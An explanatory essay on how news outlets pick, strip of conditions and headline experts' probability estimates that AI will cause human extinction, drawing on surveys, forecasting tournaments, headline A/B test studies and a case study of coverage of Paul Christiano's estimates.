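# How the Media Select and Amplify Alarming Estimates of Human Extinction

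## What the figures are and how widely they vary

Scientists, technology executives and authors now publicly state how likely they think artificial intelligence (AI) is to destroy humanity. Most give a percentage, and the percentages vary widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science (making AI systems pursue what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. CBS News used the figure in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). A month later Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers, lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, at less than 0.01%.

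The four figures are estimates, not measurements, and they mostly concern different quantities, so the differences between them don't mean that at least three are badly wrong.

The usual name for such a figure is p(doom), with p for probability. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk. For more than a decade, it remained shorthand among the forum's readers and some AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI. In September 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) discussed p(doom) for the general readership of the news site Axios.

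A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction, but the term doesn't specify which other catastrophes count. Extinction is the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", also includes any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse from which nobody ever recovers or a world in which people survive but have lost all control to machines. Some writers, including the data journalist Shendruk in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), treat p(doom) as the probability of extinction alone. Others include permanent disempowerment, so a p(doom) of 20% may cover futures in which billions of people are alive.

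All of these figures are personal judgements. Anyone can check a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain, because it should rain on about seven in ten such days. Human extinction has no past cases to count, and nobody would be left to check the forecast. Data on smaller disasters are of limited help. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, takes terrorism as a nearly ideal case. Researchers catalogued the deaths in more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that they follow a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack over the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because the pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls and the calculation extends it another ten-millionfold. The data for AI are even poorer,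 because any deaths so far come from present systems and the worry is about later ones.

Shendruk complains that a percentage makes a claim with no data behind it seem scientific. That is a fair description of the evidence, but a judgement without statistics can still rest on arguments that people can examine.

### Four things a figure needs

A listener can't interpret a percentage without knowing which outcome it covers, by what date, on what condition, and whether it reflects only the speaker's own reasoning or also takes other people's views into account.

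Changing only the outcome and date that forecasters are asked about can change their estimate several hundredfold, as the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts on various threats and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The organisers offered incentives for accuracy and for good written reasons. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median answers (the middle ones when all the answers are ordered by size).

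| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The 12% and the 0.02% both come from the same group of about 30 AI experts, and either could appear in an article as "what experts think about AI catastrophe". Other well-known odds are for different outcomes, such as the even chance that the astronomer Martin Rees gave in 2003 for the survival of present civilisation. Articles can get dates wrong just as easily. Hubinger wrote of "the next decade", which from September 2026 runs to 2036, but Shendruk, in an article critical of such numbers, restates this as a chance of destruction by 2030. The AI experts' median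 estimate of the chance of extinction by 2050 is 55 times their estimate for 2030.

Irving's 50% is a conditional estimate. It applies only if someone builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. To get an overall figure, one has to multiply it by the chance that this happens. Someone who says 50% given superintelligence, and thinks its arrival is 60% likely, has an overall estimate of 30%, plus whatever risk remains in a world without it. Some of the tournament's participants answered follow-up questions of this kind. The superforecasters among them had put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.225%. When asked to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, they put extinction at 1%. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The two questions were worded slightly differently, so the comparisons are rough.

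Some estimators build the whole figure out of conditions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, looking ahead to 2070, gave 65% that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, and 80% that there will then be strong incentives to build and deploy them. He gave 40% that systems which do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to make than superficially attractive ones which do, and 65% that some deployed systems will then seek power on a scale that does, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. Each number assumes the ones before it, so they multiply:

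0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

A journalist could truthfully quote 65%, 40% or 14% from this one calculation. The method also has a known weakness, which is that it can treat related stages as independent. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Silver probably went wrong by ignoring that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.

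Speakers most often leave out the last item. In June 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, Hinton said his own impression was more than 50%, but that his estimate fell to 10–20% once he allowed for the views of others. Both are honest answers to "what is your p(doom)?", and an audience that hears only one cannot tell which it is. The difference also matters to anyone who treats agreement between estimates as evidence. If a prominent thinker names 5% and others move towards it out of deference, as titotal suspects happens, ten similar figures may contain little more information than one.

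### Surveys of AI researchers

Well-known estimators are a small and unusual group. The best-known survey of less famous researchers dates from late 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. One question asked for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within 100 years. Among the 655 people who answered it, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

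A few high answers can pull the mean, or ordinary average, well above the median, or middle answer. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 15.6%, higher than four of the five answers. If the last researcher changes 60% to 95%, the mean rises to 22.6% and the median stays at 5%. Low answers can't pull the mean down as far because nobody can answer below zero. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports similarly lopsided answers from a 2019 survey, with a median of 2% and a mean of 7% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. The median is a better guide to the typical respondent's view, while the mean shows that a minority is very worried.

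The wording of the question also affected the answers. AI Impacts asked other respondents a version without the 100-year limit, and they gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. It asked another group how likely humans were to be wiped out or disempowered because they failed to control advanced AI, and that group gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. These results are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could end or disempower humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. The inconsistency is between groups, since no respondent saw more than one of the questions. Grace and colleagues found larger wording effects elsewhere in the survey and count them as evidence against the accuracy of the answers. They also note that only 15% of the people they contacted took part.

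The public's estimates depend far more on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for a percentage, their median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for odds of "1 in X". According to titotal, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold change with no new information about AI. At least one of the two answers must be extremely inaccurate, and perhaps both are. AI researchers' estimates may be more stable, but even the second digit of the 14.4% figure is not reliable.

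Later surveys have mostly asked about something other than the probability of extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 78% of the AI experts questioned agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that many of them knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems, which is a view about policy and not a probability. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and existential threat was not the main worry. This is consistent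 with the 5% median, because a person can think extinction is 5% likely and still name disinformation as their main worry.

Estimates depend on who answers at least as much as on how the question is worded. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, organisers asked the audience nearly the same question before the talks as researchers had answered in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% and a median answer in the 40–60% band. The paper attributes the difference from the researchers' answers largely to the audience having selected itself, and partly to changes in the question and two more years of AI progress.

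### Experts against skilled forecasters

The 2022 tournament compared the forecasts of subject experts with those of superforecasters, who are skilled at prediction. The AI experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. The gap was smaller for all causes together, where the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters on extinction, and 20% and 9% on a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's forecasts. In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute picked 22 people because they disagreed. The concerned group put the probability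 of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, the experts 8.6%. Over all 38 questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate, and individual accuracy did not correlate with views on long-term risk. These results therefore don't show that the experts' 3% is right. They are some evidence that the superforecasters' 0.38% is too low, because the superforecasters underestimated AI progress and their own answers more than quadrupled when they assumed very capable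 AI by 2070.

Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel of AI experts for the chance, under different assumptions about AI progress, that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median by 2100 of 2% if progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if by then AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These figures are for mass death, not extinction, and must be labelled that way if they appear next to Hubinger's.

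For 2030 the same experts gave 0.08% and 1%. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 exercise, experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each carry at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. The two panels may disagree at least tenfold about the next few years, but more probably "catastrophic" covers much milder harm in the MIT exercise.

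### How a figure travels

These judgements reach the public through a chain of people and companies, each with some choice about what to pass on. An estimator arrives at a figure, often because an interviewer or publisher has asked for one. An editor puts it in a headline or on a book cover, with or without its date and condition. Platforms show it to only some users, and readers click, share, buy or scroll past. In response, the estimator gets invitations, sales, followers and criticism before the next interviewer asks for a figure.

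## Why alarming figures attract readers and what readers take from them

An editor who puts a chance of human extinction in a headline is competing for very little of readers' time. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reports that most internet users spend less than five minutes a month on the 25 biggest news sites combined. Many people now find individual articles on social media instead of reading a whole newspaper, so each article has to attract its own readers. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) calls this change the "unbundling of journalism".

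Online outlets can also measure which headlines attract readers. A headline's click-through rate is the number of clicks it gets divided by the number of times it is displayed. To choose between two headlines for one article, a site runs an A/B test, showing one to a random half of its visitors and the other to the rest. After enough visits, the editor keeps the headline with the higher rate. If alarming versions win slightly more often, an outlet that always keeps the winner will publish more of them, and its writers will learn to suggest more of them, even if nobody intends to frighten readers.

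Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) report in *The Upworthy Research Archive* that the American site Upworthy, founded in 2012, ran a randomised trial for every article it published. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story before testing began. Gligorić and colleagues write that 80 million people visited the site in November 2013, and that the style Upworthy and its rivals developed, now called clickbait, spread so widely that Facebook changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to limit it.

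How much a click is worth depends on how the outlet earns its money. An outlet funded by advertising earns the same from a reader who finds an important condition in the sixth paragraph and leaves annoyed as from one who leaves satisfied. An outlet funded by subscriptions needs readers to renew. An alarming headline may bring a new reader to the subscription page, but a subscriber who keeps finding the articles tamer than their headlines has a reason to cancel. Book buyers pay once, usually before reading, so sales depend mostly on the title, the cover and the author's interviews. Advertising therefore gives the strongest reason to oversell a single article, while a book benefits more from one claim that people remember. Many news outlets rely on both advertising and subscriptions, and their editors also have reputations to protect.

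Only 40% of readers go beyond the headline, according to *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a paper on training people to spot clickbait. If the date and condition attached to a p(doom) appear only in the body of the article, most readers will never see them.

### What the headline tests found

Robertson and colleagues used Upworthy's records to find out whether negative words attract clicks. The data cover 22,743 randomised tests of about 105,000 headline versions, which were displayed more than 370 million times and clicked about 5.7 million times. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before they received the data. They excluded tests that did not compare different headlines, which left 12,448 tests and 53,699 headlines. They then used a standard word list to count the positive and negative words in each headline. The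 most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". Each test compared headlines for the same story, so differences between stories cannot explain why one headline in a test got more clicks than another.

In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

The 2.3% is a small relative rise. If 1 reader in 100 clicks on a headline, which is close to Upworthy's average of 1.39%, one more negative word raises the rate from 1% to 1.023%, or from 100 clicks to about 102 per 10,000 readers. A site that displays the headline a million times gets 230 extra clicks, worth $4.60 at a hypothetical advertising rate of $20 per thousand page views. An outlet would notice the difference only over thousands of headlines.

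Other features of a headline can matter much more. In one Upworthy test of four headlines for a story about marijuana, the best had a click-through rate of 0.94%, more than 60% higher than the worst, at 0.58%. Gligorić and colleagues analysed 24,333 pairs of headlines from the Upworthy archive. A headline with a negative-emotion word that the other lacked had about 20% better odds of winning, while positive words had no clear effect. Yet their statistical model, which used negative-emotion words and ten other features of the wording, predicted the winner only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

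The two analyses agree about negative words, but they use the same data, so the second is not an independent replication. Matias (2024), who helped compile the Upworthy archive, reports that the site's system may not have randomized visitors properly in 22% of the tests, probably because of a storage glitch between June 2013 and January 2014. Both teams repeated their analyses without those tests and got nearly identical results.

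Robertson and colleagues found that words connected with sadness attracted clicks, but words connected with fear slightly discouraged them. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of fear words lowered the odds of a click by 0.7%. The researchers had predicted that fear words would attract clicks. They suggest that fear may encourage sharing, which is public, more than clicking, which is private. If so, a frightening estimate may get more of its readers from people who share it than from people who choose it from a page of headlines.

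These experiments cover one website between January 2013 and April 2015. Its stories were mostly about everyday life and entertainment, its readers had chosen a site that advertised itself as positive, and its headlines drew fewer clicks over time, perhaps because the style was no longer new. It is uncertain how well the 2.3% figure applies to a news site in 2026.

The tests also concern words, not probabilities. CBS News put Hubinger's "more than 10%" in its headline, and a word count would give that headline the same score if the figure were 1% or 90%. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing clicks on the same story with different probabilities of extinction. It is reasonable to guess that a larger p(doom) attracts more readers, since it makes the news worse and more surprising. Any large outlet with a testing system could check this in a day, and some may have done so privately.

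### How people react to rare disasters

Readers who click on an alarming figure may still not be worried by it. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Peter Sandman (2016) draws on more than 40 years as a risk communication consultant to explain why. He wrote the piece after an *Atlantic* article compared the risks of car crashes and mass extinction.

A rare disaster is awful, which is a reason to take precautions, but also unlikely, which is a reason not to worry. People find it hard to keep both in mind while they decide what to do, and they tend to focus on one and ignore or dispute the other. According to Sandman, their choice depends mostly on how upsetting they find the danger. Sandman calls this "outrage", a term that includes fear as well as anger. Extinction ought to upset people a great deal, because it is exotic and memorable and kills everyone at once.

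Sandman gives several reasons why it often doesn't. Some people find the fear unbearable and go into denial, as many did about nuclear war during the Cold War. Others are convinced that nothing can prevent the disaster, or that preventing it is someone else's job. Some dislike the proposed precautions more than the danger, and people who look forward to the benefits of AI have a motive to think its risks are small. When a catastrophe seems extremely unlikely, people round its probability down to zero.

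People torn between the two reactions may also lean towards whichever one the speaker neglects. When a campaigner stresses how horrific a disaster would be, they answer that it's too unlikely to bother with, but when an official stresses how unlikely it is, they answer that it's too awful to live with. Sandman calls this the risk communication seesaw, and advises anyone who wants to alarm such an audience to stress how unlikely the disaster is. On this view, a 5% estimate given reluctantly by a cautious scientist could worry some readers more than a 50% estimate from a committed activist.

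Sandman's evidence is mainly professional experience, with some general psychology, and AI was only one of several examples. But one can use the account to guess how readers would interpret figures of very different sizes.

Many readers would treat a 0.1% chance of extinction as zero. With about 8 billion people alive, that chance is equivalent on average to 8 million deaths, but readers have to do the multiplication to see how serious it is. An outlet has little use for such a number unless it can add a vivid comparison.

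A 10% chance of extinction is too large to dismiss, and most people have some sense of what one in ten means. It also leaves a 90% chance that the disaster doesn't happen. Two readers can therefore understand the figure correctly and react differently. One may think that even a 1% chance of crashing would be enough to ground every airliner, and the other that things will probably be fine.

A reader can't dismiss a disaster as unlikely when its estimated probability is 99%. Anyone who doesn't accept the figure has to reject the person who gave it, and Sandman notes that most people already have a stereotype of such a person as a ragged man on the pavement with a handwritten sign about the end of the world. A reader who accepts the figure may conclude that there is nothing left to do. The most striking figure could therefore get the most clicks but lead fewer people to act than a lower one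 would, though nobody seems to have tested this either.

The closest evidence comes from *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, was 5%. Participants thought society should devote far more resources to preventing extinction, but said the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority. Taken literally, these answers imply that Hubinger's 10% is double the typical American's estimate but still too low to make prevention the highest priority. But people may be poor judges of how they would react to a real 30% chance. Reasoned arguments did little to change how important participants thought prevention was.

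Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Most of the team work for advocacy groups, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. People's reactions also vary. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes research in which the kind of doomsday belief people held predicted whether they wanted to prevent global threats or ignore them.

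### What extinction stories change in readers' minds

Critics of extinction headlines often also complain that these stories draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 in the United States. The second, that May, had 3,000 split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

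Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, one about present harms and one about benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing quality similar across topics.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. Their readers rated AI's capability to cause existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest staying the same. The third experiment also found a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they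 had run.

Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of present harms too, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the difference was 0.12 points, which could be chance. The critics' best support comes from the second experiment, where readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Respondents in the third experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

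These experiments are fairly strong evidence against the idea that an extinction headline makes individual readers care less about bias or misinformation, at least in the short run. They tested a few headlines in one sitting, so they can't measure the effect of years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, points out that the experiments also leave open what happens to research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Distraction is more plausible there, because a regulator who assigns staff to one problem has fewer left for the other, while a reader can worry about both at once.

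Longer texts can also shift opinions, though not always in the expected way. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave another 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms. One passage compared the power of future AI to that of nuclear weapons.

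After reading it, these participants took a darker view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data fit a change in view better than no change by a factor of about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing, a measure known as the Bayes factor. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the belief closest to extinction. Participants answered different questions on that subject before and after reading, which makes a change harder to detect. Hou and colleagues conclude that the content of a text may matter more than its style, so readers may react to the claim that AI could kill everyone even when the writer states it soberly.

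None of these experiments asked readers for a percentage, but the organisers of the Harvard event asked attendees for one before and after it. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk, followed by a discussion in which the moderator, Greg Kestin, also raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote, compares the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if development goes largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

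The median rose from 50% to 70%, which looks like a much bigger change. Most of the difference between the two rises arises because people chose between broad bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the paper treats each band as its midpoint, so the median can only move in jumps. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. A journalist could still accurately write that one talk raised the typical estimate by 20 points.

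Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it, for a mean rise of 12 points. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously, so applying the 12-point rise to someone who reads a headline on a phone would be risky. But the pattern makes sense, because someone who has never thought about the question has no earlier estimate to hold on to.

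### What the public answers when pollsters ask

The polling company Public First surveyed Americans online for the news site Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, days after Hubinger's figure became news. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency, 17% of respondents thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% saw a small one and 7% saw none. The rest gave no opinion.

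An outlet could accurately report 17%, 63% or 78% from this one question. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, used 63% and described a judgement about the size of a risk as fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in its subheading that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk". If this is also the Public First poll, the subheading was milder than the answers, because those two-thirds include everyone who thought destruction almost certain.

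The answers are also hard to turn into probabilities. A person who thinks extinction has a 5% chance might reasonably call the risk small, moderate or large. Without answers to the same question from a week earlier, the poll can't show how much Hubinger's estimate changed anyone's mind. YouGov had already found that concern about AI ending the human race grew after March 2025, so some of the worry is older than the September headlines.

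Other polls suggest that many people hold these beliefs loosely. Android Central reported on a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025 under a headline about most Americans thinking AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same survey, 61% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. AI could destroy humanity without surpassing human intelligence, but the usual argument for extinction assumes that it will surpass it. Many respondents probably meant only that each outcome sounded possible.

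People also worry about some other dangers more than extinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Hoes and Gilardi found the same pattern two years earlier. Views on policy are less settled. In the Public First poll, 48% supported a pause in developing more advanced systems and 31% wanted to continue, whereas CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

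A poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026 gives the clearest sign that people can expect AI to cause human extinction without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% of all voters expected extinction but left AI off that list, only about 7% of those who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, hardly more than the share among all voters.

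## How a qualified estimate becomes one headline figure

Most people who come across a p(doom) estimate never see the original statement. For a few well-known estimates, both the original statement and the articles that repeated it are available, so readers can trace the number through each version and see where each condition was dropped.

### Paul Christiano's two answers

Paul Christiano led the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models, and left in 2021. In April 2023, while running the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, he gave an interview to Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency. The episode, *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), lasts almost two hours, and news outlets reported two sentences from it.

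The hosts asked about the "doom scenario" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than 20 years that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) quotes the reply most fully. Christiano saw "maybe something like" a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Christiano also expected about a year of accelerating change once AI became important, in which many disasters would feel like AI problems because they came so soon after it. Christiano's overall estimate was "more up to a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level.

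The 50% therefore covers more kinds of disaster than the 10–20%, and it applies only if human-level AI already exists. Christiano didn't say on the podcast what "doom" included.

Christiano published a written breakdown on 27 April, largely because he had seen people misinterpret the spoken figures. He uses "powerful AI" in it to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it divides |
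|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

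The largest figure is a sum of outcomes that don't overlap:

22% + 9% + 15% = 46%

The sum leaves out the 11% for deaths in a takeover because the 22% already includes it. Outcomes in which most humans die account for 20 of the 46 percentage points. In the outcomes that make up the other 26, most humans survive at least the first ten years, either under AI control or in a world that has gone permanently wrong in some other way. "Most" means more than half, so even the 20% is not a probability of extinction.

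The spoken 50% seems to correspond to the written 46%. The spoken 10–20% is closest to the 11%, although "many or most" is a looser condition than "most". Christiano asked readers to treat all the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that an answer of 50% on one day might be 33% or 66% on another. Only the 15% had much to do with Christiano's own work, and Christiano advised against deferring even to that. In the discussion that followed, Christiano gave a separate 50% estimate for a takeover by human-built systems if nobody tried to prevent one.

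### The headlines of May 2023

The news articles came out about a week after the breakdown. On 3 May, *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (Cuthbertson, 2023) covered the interview for the Independent, and *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) did so for Fortune. Business Insider published its article the same day, and TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* used that article as its source. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, published by the technology news site Futurism, used a figure that nobody else had put in a headline.

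| Outlet | Figure in the headline | Job title in the headline | Where the other figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (Cuthbertson) | 50% | "ChatGPT creator" | Nowhere |
| Business Insider | 50% | "Ex-OpenAI researcher" | In a bullet point under the headline |
| TechRadar | 50% | "One of ChatGPT's creators" | In the article |
| Fortune (Bove) | 10 to 20% | "OpenAI's former top safety researcher" | In the article |
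| Futurism (Al-Sibai) | 20% | "Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher" | In the article |

All three headlines with 50% left out the condition that human-level AI must come first. Al-Sibai's 20% is the top of Christiano's range, and the article gives the whole range in its second paragraph. A reader who saw only the headlines could have seen 50%, 20% or 10–20% from the same interview, without knowing that the 50% was for a different outcome.

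The Independent's readers had the least chance of working out that Christiano's "doom" didn't always mean extinction. Cuthbertson mentioned the condition on the 50% estimate, but introduced the figure by writing that Christiano saw a significant chance of the technology leading to the destruction of humanity. In Christiano's own breakdown, outcomes in which most people survive make up more than half of the probability of "doom".

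Bove's headline is the most accurate of the five. It keeps both the range and the outcome, a takeover with many or most humans dead. But it is 24 words long, compared with 10 for the Independent's, and editors who want a short headline have to cut something.

Coverage also changed how Christiano was described. He left OpenAI well over a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. "ChatGPT creator" has some basis, because he had helped develop the method of training on human feedback that OpenAI used for it, but the title makes him sound like someone warning the public about his own product. TechRadar's only source for his role was Business Insider, which called him a "former OpenAI researcher" who led an alignment team. TechRadar changed this to "one of ChatGPT's creators". It also wrote that the takeover would happen "eventually", a word that isn't in the quotations it used.

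None of the five articles used the written breakdown, although Bove quoted an older online discussion in which Christiano explained leaving OpenAI. Business Insider asked Christiano for comment outside working hours and published before getting a reply. If it had waited a few hours, it might have found the 22%, 20% and 46% figures.

The podcast's hosts used the smaller figure to promote the episode. In the newsletter *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, Hoffman put the chance at 10–20%, called the odds "low(ish)" and told readers that this was not a drill. Evidently, the promotion could sound alarming without the 50% figure. But Hoffman also changed the outcome from a takeover in which many or most humans die to misalignment with a catastrophic outcome for the human race, which could describe almost any outcome on Christiano's list.

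Not all misreadings of Christiano have been alarming. In 2019, the first draft of his essay on how AI might fail led some journalists to conclude that a sudden or violent takeover was fairly unlikely.

### An assumption about meteorites

Christiano at least believed his numbers. In 2016, several news outlets relied on a figure that had never been anyone's estimate when they reported that the average person is more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash.

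The estimate comes from the *Stern Review*, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change led by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government. Cutting emissions costs money now and mostly benefits people who live later, so Stern's team had to decide how much the welfare of later generations should count. Economists express this as a pure time discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less for each year it is delayed. Stern's team argued that being born later is no reason to count for less, and that the only good reason for a discount is that later generations might not exist, because something like a meteorite could wipe out humanity first.

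On this argument the discount rate is the same thing as an assumed yearly chance of extinction. If the rate is δ, the probability that humanity still exists after *t* years is e^(−δt). For a rate of 0.1% and a period of 100 years:

e^(−0.001 × 100) = e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905

That leaves a 9.5% chance of extinction within the century. Compounding a 99.9% annual chance of survival over 100 years gives the same answer, since 0.999^100 is also about 0.905. The result is slightly less than 100 × 0.1% = 10% because humanity can only die out once.

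Of the several annual rates the team considered, 1.5% implies a 78% chance of extinction within a century, which they rejected as implausibly high. Even 0.1% seemed high to them. If it had been true in the past, they wrote, "it would be remarkable that the human race had lasted this long". At that rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years, roughly the time since farming began, is about 1 in 22,000. They used 0.1% because it was low for a discount rate, so future people would count for nearly as much as present ones. They had no evidence that it was the true risk of extinction, and didn't need any for that purpose.

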